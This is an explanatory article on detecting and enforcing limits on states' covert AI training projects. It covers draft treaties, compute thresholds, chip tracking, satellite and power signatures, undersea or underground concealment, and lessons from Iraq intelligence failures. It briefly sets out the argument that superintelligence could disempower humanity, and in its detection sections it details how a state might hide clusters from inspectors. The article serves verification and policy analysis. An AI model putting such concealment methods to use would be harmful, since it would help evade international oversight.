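# Enforcing international responses against states suspected of covert AI weapons development

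## What there is to enforce, and who enforces it now

In arms control, enforcement is what other states do when they suspect a government of secretly building a forbidden weapon. They may demand an explanation, send inspectors, impose sanctions or, in rare cases, attack. Most of the experience comes from weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, each of which has its own treaty. As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits how powerful an AI system a state may build, and most research on enforcing such limits consists of proposals. A government worried about a rival's hidden AI programme must therefore decide what it objects to before it can ask anyone to act.

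A covert AI project is AI development that a state hides from other states, whether or not an agreement forbids it. It usually centres on a training run, the computation that produces an AI model. Engineers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations it performs (FLOP), and a large run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The run produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, which the owner can copy like any other file. A covert AI weapons project is one through which the state seeks a means of attack or coercion, a purpose that may not be evident from the chips, the run or the weights.

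### Why "weapon" is hard to apply

A data centre can train a model that steers drones, breaks into foreign computer networks or answers customers' letters. Often one model can do several of these jobs. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help engineers repair them or intelligence officers exploit them. Governments plan on this overlap. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that directs US security agencies to "adapt the best commercial and open-source technologies for mission use", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Where armed forces use commercial technology in this way, a foreign observer who finds a large civilian training run learns very little about how the model will be used.

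The word "weapon" fits even less well when a state is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks. The word normally implies hostile intent, but other states could have reason to fear such a project without it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that such a system could permanently disempower humanity whatever its builders wanted, because present training methods do not let developers choose a model's goals. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental tasks, to come first and perhaps to speed up the development of superintelligence by automating AI research. If they are right, a state has reason to fear a neighbour's project even when that neighbour only hopes to cure diseases. Governments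 that doubt the argument about goals may still fear the military and economic lead the project would bring.

The older treaties also had to deal with materials that have innocent uses. Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention, legality depends on purpose, so a microbe that is lawful in a vaccine plant becomes unlawful when the quantity has no peaceful justification. The nuclear regime relies much more on accounting for materials. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must declare their nuclear material, so an undeclared stock of enriched uranium is a violation even if no one has proved that a bomb design exists.

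A test of purpose is poorly suited to AI because a general model has many uses, and its owner can decide on a military one after training. It is better to track computing resources, and Scher and colleagues propose counting chips and FLOP much as nuclear inspectors count uranium. However, a limit on computation applies equally to a medical model and a cyberweapon.

### The rules in December 2026

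In February 2026, the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), one of a series of intergovernmental meetings, produced a set of non-binding principles for military AI. They cover responsible use by armed forces, so a state could follow them fully and still train any model it liked in secret.

On 29 September 2026, American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments to their own government ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI). *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the commitments as voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. None of this gives foreign governments a right to inspect American laboratories, and it does not cover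 projects that a state runs itself.

The arrangement closest to the subject is the channel between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Presidents Trump and Xi asked for it at their Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the summit with making the two governments more pragmatic about AI. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* said one of its less noticed achievements was to start building institutions to address mutual vulnerabilities. Those institutions have been slow to develop. China's commerce ministry announced in September that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

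Two days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments said that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what kinds of notification each side owed the other. Six weeks later, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still spoke of a risk-notification channel as something he hoped to build with China, together with an exchange of standards for testing models (ifeng, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026).

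The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military action on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese readout in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but the readout does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the US-China AI dialogue should take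 up next, still noted that the next session was due that month. The two leaders next meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The two governments have agreed to a communication line that either can use to ask the other about an AI incident. They have not announced any duty to answer truthfully or any right to check the answer. The pledge on human involvement, if both sides regard it as a pledge, concerns the use of AI in war, so a hidden training run would not break it.

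### Breaking a treaty and alarming a rival

A state can alarm its rivals without breaking a treaty. India and Pakistan had not joined the NPT, so their nuclear tests in May 1998 did not violate it, but the UN Security Council condemned the tests anyway. Iran had joined, so when its hidden nuclear work was revealed in 2002, its accusers could point to specific obligations it had failed to meet and demand that it remedy those failures.

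Almost any covert AI project today would be like the Indian case. The state that discovers it can protest, retaliate within the law or speed up its own development, but it cannot say that the other state has broken a commitment on AI. American policy towards Chinese AI already works this way. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, as AsiaOne reports. The United States did not need a treaty or an international finding to do this. The disadvantage is that a suspected state has no agreed standard by which it could clear itself, and so has less reason to allow inspections.

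An AI project can, however, break rules that have nothing to do with AI. A government that uses a model to design a pathogen for war violates the BWC, and the model is then evidence in a biological weapons case. An attack on another country's power grid may be unlawful whether a person or a program carries it out. Law already exists for these uses, but there is a gap at the earlier stage, when a state is building a general capability and has not yet used it against anyone.

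### How the WMD regimes bring a case to the Security Council

The nuclear enforcement process is the most developed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examine a state's declared material and look for undeclared activity. The agency reports their findings to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, 13 chosen for their advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected. The Board can issue a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that a state has broken its obligations, and refer the matter to the Security Council. Only the Council can then order sanctions or authorise force, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, stress that the agency supplies information and has no power to punish.

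Enforcement works similarly for chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with 193 member states, can send inspectors on routine visits, fact-finding missions and challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site at another state's request. A 41-member Executive Council considers the results. The full conference of members can suspend a state's rights, as it did with Syria, and grave cases can go to the Security Council.

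The BWC has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another may consult it and then complain to the Security Council, with whatever evidence its own intelligence services have gathered. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while party to the convention until defectors exposed it. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected one proposed verification method for the BWC because it might reveal proprietary information. The same objection would come up over AI, where private companies hold the most valuable models and guard the methods behind them.

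Even the full nuclear sequence depends on politics at its last stage. Iran's exposure led to inspections, a referral and UN sanctions, and in 2015 to an agreement under which Iran limited its programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, when IAEA reports still showed Iran in compliance. AI currently has none of the earlier stages. Nobody has a duty to declare a training run, there are no inspectors to visit one, and no board could make a finding. A state with evidence of a covert AI project could take it straight to the Security Council as a threat to peace, much as a BWC member would, but it would have no convention to cite.

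### The MIRI draft

The most detailed plan for filling this gap comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence built with current methods as a likely cause of human extinction. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can make it safe, which the group thinks could take decades. No government has adopted the agreement, and the group says the political will does not yet exist.

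The draft's central rule would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. A second rule would prohibit any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could go on using existing models, but the draft would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for the limits on computation.

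These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so both would have exceeded the ceiling. Scher and colleagues argue that the ceiling should be low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous and because a given amount of computation yields a more capable model each year. That yearly improvement also means a ceiling that is safe when the agreement is signed may be too high a few years later, so the draft lets the parties revise it.

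Rough arithmetic shows how the two rules fit together. Suppose each H100 delivers 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its peak at low numerical precision, which is an assumption that favors a cheating state. Sixteen chips would then reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24. The hardware cap thus makes a single small hidden room nearly useless for a forbidden run. To reach 10^24 FLOP within a month, a state would need just under 400 chips, worth about $12 million at the same prices. That is still far fewer than the thousands of chips that Scher and colleagues associate with frontier development. Under such an agreement, proof that a state had broken the rule would not by itself show that it was close to anything dangerous, and the other parties would have to judge the two separately.

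An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and others could join later. Membership would deliberately start small because two parties can change a rule faster than two hundred. States would find chips by combining supply-chain records, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections with national technical means (their own satellites, sensors and signals collection). They could respond to a violator with export controls, sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, with sabotage, seizure or force, which the draft calls protective action.

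Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through verification, and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence worse, though a reader who thinks extinction very unlikely will weigh the risks differently. They also expect nearly every other state to follow once the United States and China agree, which is plausible for states that depend on both for chips and trade, but not certain.

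The composition of the Council seems to me the weaker point of the design, though that judgement

 rests mainly on one precedent. The founding members are also the two states most able to run a large covert project, so accuser, accused and judge could coincide. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had a joint commission that decided by consensus. When Washington reported Russian non-compliance in January 2023, Moscow suspended its participation the next month, and Washington later revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Wasil and colleagues recount the episode; no third body was there to rule on it. The MIRI draft looks better suited to holding other countries back than to settling a charge between its two founders.

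### How an AI project differs from a nuclear one

The draft borrows its logic from nuclear control, with chips in the place of uranium. The table sets out how far the likeness goes.

| | Nuclear weapons project | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Physical signature | Reactors or enrichment plants, and radioactive material that inspectors can sample and weigh | Chips and a large power supply, in a building like any other data centre |
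| Civilian use | Real, but power reactors normally run on uranium far below weapons grade | Pervasive; one model can serve business and attack |
| Speed | Usually years to build the plants | Weeks or months for a training run, once the chips are in place |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | Weights copy like any file |
| Agreed prohibitions | Binding treaty with inspections | None that limit development |

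Chips are the best argument for the nuclear comparison. They are expensive, few companies can make the advanced ones, and a frontier project needs thousands, so other states can try to count them. But counting chips is less useful than counting uranium, because so many are already in ordinary commercial use and better algorithms keep reducing the number needed for a given result. The comparison is weaker still because model weights can be copied. Losing an enrichment plant takes away a state's means of making more material, but a state that loses a data centre may still have the finished weights on a drive elsewhere, though it would need chips to run them on a large scale.

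Speed may be the hardest difference to manage. Arms controllers try to ensure that breakout time, the time a state needs to reach a forbidden capability once it starts in earnest, is longer than the time other states need to respond. Iran's hidden sites became public in August 2002, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. A training run of a few months could be completed many times in that interval. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would give the nearest Chinese company about six months to catch up, so a response as slow as the one to Iran would come years after the lead it was meant to protect had gone.

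## Finding signs of a hidden AI project

Other states can respond to a covert AI project only after they notice it. A large project needs thousands of chips, a building, a power supply and people with rare skills, and a foreign government can look for each of these. Most of these signs are harder to detect when the project is smaller, so the chance of finding it depends largely on the size of its cluster (the linked chips used to train a model).

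### Size and power

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts by itself, and about 1.3 kilowatts with its share of the servers, network and other equipment. A cluster of 10,000 therefore needs about 13 megawatts (MW), and one of 100,000 about 130 MW. Published figures vary depending on what is counted. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a round 10 MW for 10,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts 100,000 chips at about 150 MW, or 200 MW with denser hardware.

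The table's figures are based on 1.3 kilowatts and, as before, 10^15 useful operations a second per chip. The cooling details and most of the comparisons with other sites come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100s | Power | Largest run in 100 days | Cooling | Sites with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | about 10^27 FLOP | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | The biggest data centres and heavy industry |
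| 10,000 | 13 MW | about 10^26 FLOP | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | about 10^25 FLOP | Air-cooled chillers | Thousands of data centres, plus large hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
| 100 | 130 kW | about 10^24 FLOP | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, plus millions of businesses |

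### Chip sales and missing chips

Chip purchases can give the earliest warning. If a government knows how many chips manufacturers have made and where most of them went, the number left over limits how many anyone could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten report the results of an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to do this from public sources. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but it could place only about 3 million, or 15% of the total, in identified facilities. Of the 4.5 million chips it didn't trace to a particular company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

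The 15% figure is less alarming than it looks, because Epoch AI was cataloguing only large, visible sites, and most of the other chips probably sit in commercial data centres that nobody has tried to map. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which collected public data on more than 500 systems, covered a similar share, 10 to 20% of world capacity. Since both efforts relied on public information, they reveal little about what an intelligence agency could find. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that American agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing power, which suggests it considers their present coverage inadequate.

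A million missing chips would fill ten clusters of 100,000, so the bound is loose, and the figures for China are even less precise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply, including what its companies rent abroad, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That range is wide enough for a state to hide many frontier training clusters. Part of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

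However, a smuggled chip is weak evidence of a weapons project, because a company that evades export controls has to hide its purchases from the US government even if it only wants to run a chatbot. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. The invoice for a university's purchase would look the same whether the chips were for its own researchers or for the army.

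Official involvement is more suspicious but still ambiguous. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) relays a report that China's state security ministry has created a team, led by the ministry's head, Chen Yixin, whose work includes helping companies buy advanced chips and smuggle them in. An intelligence service can presumably forge paperwork better than a private trader, so foreign analysts should trust the records less. But the ministry may just be trying to keep Chinese industry supplied. Broken or unsold chips may also look like missing ones in the records, and chips that a state makes for itself may never appear in foreign sales data.

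### Cooling, buildings and electricity

From above, a data centre differs from a warehouse mainly in its cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but gives off as much heat as a much larger building. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. The operator of a 1,000-chip cluster can use the same air-cooled chillers as a supermarket, and the cooling equipment for 100 chips looks like ordinary office air conditioning.

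The evidence for a limit near 10 MW comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. That is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open-source analysis. An intelligence agency with better images might find smaller sites. Their limit, however, is for a facility that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is trying to hide one, they do not rule out sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. Drones and aircraft give finer detail than satellites, but they also photograph only the exterior, and they need access to the other state's airspace.

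Construction can reveal a data centre months before it begins to operate. Successive satellite images can show new foundations, a substation and a cooling plant, and Epoch AI confirmed many of the sites it studied by comparing such images with building permits and company documents. This works poorly when a state puts its chips into an existing factory, and even a perfect image does not show what a data centre is for.

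Electricity records offer a check on what the images show. A training cluster draws a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. A steady load of 13 MW could therefore be a training cluster, but an analyst would need other evidence to confirm it. A suspected state can also order the utility not to share its records, or avoid creating them by generating power on site. Some commercial data centres also generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection, so on-site generation is not suspicious in itself.

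Sensors near a suspected site can detect vibration and noise from cooling machinery, or electromagnetic emissions from the computers. They have to be close, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a known building but are of little use for searching a whole country.

### People and communications

An insider, like the defectors who exposed the Soviet biological programme, can explain what a project is for, which investigators can't learn from a chip invoice or a satellite image. Someone is less likely to talk when the staff is small, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect small facilities to leave fewer human traces. Informants can also be wrong. A technician who maintains the servers may not know what the model is for, and a defector seeking asylum has a reason to exaggerate.

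Changes in what specialists publish and where they work are a subtler sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly inferred a secret bomb project. The same reasoning is less reliable for AI. Leading companies already keep many of their methods secret and often recruit one another's researchers, so a scientist who stops publishing has probably taken a better-paid job. A sudden move of many specialists to one remote town would be more informative, but a team training a model on only 1,000 chips could be small enough to avoid such a move.

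Intercepted communications have a similar weakness. During training, the chips exchange huge amounts of data over cables inside the building, where an outside listener cannot reach them. Only occasional traffic, such as datasets and software updates, enters or leaves the building, and an operator can disconnect the cluster from outside networks altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the cluster size at which interception fails, since it depends more on the target's discipline than on the number of chips. Intercepts of officials discussing budgets or deliveries would probably be more useful than the cluster's own traffic, though officials exaggerate and a state that suspects eavesdropping can plant a false story.

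### Why a stricter limit is harder to police

*How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026) is the first systematic attempt to find where such methods stop working. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcing a limit on computing power into three tasks. Inspectors must stop the owners of monitored chips from breaking the rules, make sure that new chips go to monitored facilities, and find the chips that are already elsewhere. They sorted the measures in eight proposals under these tasks and asked at what cluster size each measure would fail, which they call its enforcement breaking point.

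Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring to work well, because inspectors can check chips individually and, as a last resort, cut the power to the whole building. Tracking new chips also looks feasible for now. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the specialised memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. The search for hidden chips would fail first. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search only once, for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Any state that expects an agreement therefore has a strong reason to hide chips before it starts.

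The lower the ceiling on training compute, the smaller the hidden project that can break it. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above ceilings that range from 10^24 FLOP, in the MIRI draft, to 10^27. To exceed the highest ceiling within 100 days, a state would need more than 100,000 H100s, which satellites would have a good chance of finding. To exceed the MIRI ceiling in the same time, it would need fewer than 120, which fit in a container or two. Physical searches cannot enforce a ceiling that low, so the parties would have to depend on chip records and informants.

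Better training methods make a hidden project harder to detect every year. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold annually. A project that requires 100,000 H100s today would then need about 33,000 in a year, 11,000 in two years, 3,700 in three and 1,200 in four. Soon after the second year, it would be too small for satellites to detect. The parties could lower the ceiling in response, but their inspectors would then have to look for ever smaller buildings. They could also restrict research into better methods, as the MIRI draft would, which would probably slow the decline. Even without restrictions, an isolated team might progress more slowly than the open field. Koopmanschap and Barten add that newer chips do the same work in less space and that new techniques let developers train one model across several distant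 sites, so a cheating state may not need a single large building.

Some military models are trained on far less hardware than any limit under discussion would allow. Shilov (2026), in *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, reports that the company, Chang Guang, later sold a satellite to Iran, which used it to target American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. Sixteen chips fill two ordinary servers. The A800 is weaker than the H100, so this cluster would have been legal even under the MIRI draft's hardware cap. Searches for large clusters can find attempts to build very capable general systems but will miss narrow tools like this one.

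### Hiding a cluster under water or underground

Teague and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether a state could escape detection by putting its chips on the seabed. Microsoft ran a sealed underwater capsule with 864 servers, drawing 0.24 MW, off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial underwater data centre modules off Hainan. The study's reference case is much larger, with 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150 to 200 MW in 75 to 100 pods spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

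Heat would rarely reveal such a site. The more water flows past the pods, the less it warms. In the study's most demanding case, 200 MW enters a layer of water 10 metres deep and 100 metres wide, and a current of 0.17 metres a second would limit the warming to 0.3°C. The sea surface temperature naturally varies by at least that much, and most open coasts have faster currents. A calm lake would warm by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when the warm upper layer does not mix with the water below. An operator would therefore avoid lakes and sheltered bays. Satellites have tracked the warm plume from a South Korean nuclear plant for 100 kilometres, but that plant produces about 5,900 MW and discharges its water at the surface.

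Sound carries further, but its source is hard to identify. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the mains frequency, and a listening device could detect this from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away. At that distance the device would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters. It would also pick up wind farms, pumping stations and ships' generators at the same pitch, and by the study's figures a single offshore wind turbine is louder than the whole cluster. A small underwater vehicle with sonar could produce a clear image of the pods, but an alert coastal state would probably detect the vehicle.

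The building work is much easier to spot. Each pod needs a pressure-resistant hull, and only about 14 to 17 countries have yards that can design and build full-sized submarines. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables of the necessary size. These ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can find any ship that switches its transponder off. Tracking the ships fails if the state laid its cables before anyone was watching or passed them off as part of an ordinary commercial project.

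Repairs would draw further attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour. Many network faults require a technician to unplug and clean a part by hand, so the operator would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep sending ships. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a wealthy state that valued secrecy far above cost would choose the seabed.

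They consider underground sites a likelier choice than submerged ones. In a mine or an excavated cavern, technicians can reach the machines on foot, the operator can generate its own power, and the digging can pass for mining or civil engineering. Once running, such a site may be easier to find than a submerged one, because it has to release its heat, usually into the air above. Nearby seismic sensors may also detect the cooling machinery unless the operator dampens the vibration. An ordinary industrial building is simpler still, because deliveries and staff arrive without attracting notice. This disguise should work best for clusters of a few thousand chips, since a factory with 100,000 would need 130 MW of power and enough cooling to match, which few factories have.

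### How much a state could hide

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, gives the most detailed public estimates of a hidden project's size and speed. It recommends a deal between the United States and China in 2029 that would delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Its supplement on covert projects estimates that if China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States enforces the plan competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) before Washington had unambiguous evidence. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

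Those percentages are low compared with recent smuggling. Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China is roughly 1.5 to 8% of a world stock of about 20 million. The comparison is rough, because the smugglers had several years, supplied many separate buyers and left evidence of nearly 300,000 chips. Even so, the supplement assumes that a government would divert a smaller share than smugglers already have, so its estimate depends heavily on American enforcement becoming much better than it has been.

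The assumption about speed is more robust, but it depends on the first one. In the scenario, a hidden project takes more than ten years to make the progress that an open race would have made in about one. *Plan A* (Larsen 2026), a post about the scenario's open questions, gives the group's best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power makes AI-driven progress six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Suppose a leading company in an open race would have had 20 million H100-equivalents, 40 times as many as the hidden project. If the same ratio holds across that wider gap, the hidden project would be about 18 times slower, with a range of 7 to 28, which agrees with the scenario. But if China had hidden 1.4% of the world's computing power, or 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the same calculation implies that the project would make that progress in less than five years.

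A hidden team could shorten this further by using better methods, since research would be public and the team could read about every new technique. The plan therefore tries to get most of its progress from larger clusters, which are harder to copy than ideas. When AI Futures Project opened the scenario to discussion, one reader objected that researchers who publish freely might discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. Methods have improved steadily in recent years, but that doesn't rule out a sudden jump. If the first reader is right, a search for large clusters would come too late.

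The group thinks that other states would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents, and that by 2040 lie detectors and better monitoring would remove the remaining doubt. The first claim is plausible, since such a project would draw about 650 MW with today's chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten already consider a project a fifth that size hard to conceal. A state could divide the chips among fifty sites of 10,000, each near the limit of what satellites can find, but it would then have fifty sets of staff and suppliers who might reveal the project. The claim about 2040 relies on lie detectors much better than any that exist now. Larsen says that members of the group had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

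The danger from a hidden cluster also depends on whether other projects keep growing. Under the AI 2040 plan, which is a managed slowdown, the open projects do keep growing, and a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would probably fall further behind them each year. Under a complete halt like the one the MIRI draft proposes, the same cluster would gain on rivals that had stopped, so the parties would have to find much smaller projects than they would under a managed slowdown.

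## Judging how strong the evidence is

Satellite images, chip records and informants raise suspicions, and a government has to judge how likely each one is to be true. Iraq is the best-documented case of such judgements, because official inquiries later compared the secret assessments with what investigators found there. Intelligence agencies missed a large Iraqi weapons programme before 1991, and in 2002 they described one that no longer existed.

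### The programme that analysts missed

In November 1990 American analysts thought Iraq unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated effort to build one. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), by a presidential commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, describes how they had underestimated Iraq's programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, defectors and inspectors revealed that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium and had built prototype centrifuges with foreign help. The IAEA had been checking Iraq's declared nuclear material for years without noticing the hidden programme. Analysts had also underestimated Iraq's biological weapons work. They thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of agent, but it eventually admitted to 30,165.

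In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its banned weapons under international supervision. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear programme, and a new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Iraq at first declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons but none of its nuclear or biological work. The inspections were more intrusive than Saddam Hussein had expected, and in July 1991 he ordered his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, to destroy undeclared weapons in secret. This removed most of the danger, but it broke the resolution's requirement for supervision and left Iraq without the records to prove that the weapons were gone.

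UNSCOM's inspectors destroyed what they could find, including more than 38,000 chemical munitions. In early 1995 they confronted Iraq about its past purchases of bacterial growth medium, which were far more than its civilian laboratories could have used. Kamil defected that August, and Iraq then admitted to its pre-war biological weapons and released a mass of documents. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of the main biological plant in 1996. It found no conclusive evidence of banned weapons after that, but each late confession had strengthened the belief that Iraq was hiding more. Inspections ended in 1998, when Iraq stopped cooperating.

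### The estimate of 2002

In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the American intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and with moderate confidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They also thought it probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agent. Each judgement relied heavily on one kind of evidence.

The main evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme was a shipment of high-strength aluminium tubes seized on its way there in 2001. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the US government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were for artillery rockets. The tubes matched the alloy and exact dimensions of those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The US Army's rocket analysts, who did not know those dimensions, advised that the tubes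 were a poor fit for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. When a CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The biological judgement rested on an Iraqi engineer with the codename Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories. That service passed on his claims but would not let the Americans question him. The US Defense Department circulated the claims in almost 100 reports. The estimate cited multiple sources for the laboratories, but the three besides Curveball had supplied one report each. American officials had already labelled one of them a fabricator, and another later took back his story.

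The judgement about Iraq's chemical weapons came mainly from satellite images of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used trucks of this type to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons again, then that the army must already have these weapons, and finally that Iraq must have restarted production. They did not carry the uncertainty of each inference into the next. They also believed that truck movements had increased since March 2002, but American satellites began photographing many more sites that month, which may explain some or all of the apparent increase.

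The Iraq Inquiry (2016) found that British ministers' public statements from late 2001 conveyed more certainty than the intelligence assessments behind them. Lord Butler's earlier inquiry judged that the intelligence available in March 2002 was "insufficiently robust" to show that Iraq was in breach of its UN obligations (Cordon, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'*). The government still published a dossier that September which, Butler said, may have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence" than it had (PBS, 2004).

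### What inspectors found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and could test some of these claims. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. It also recognised at once that documents purporting to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forged. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The CIA had been able to obtain copies since October but established that they were forged only at about the same time as the IAEA.

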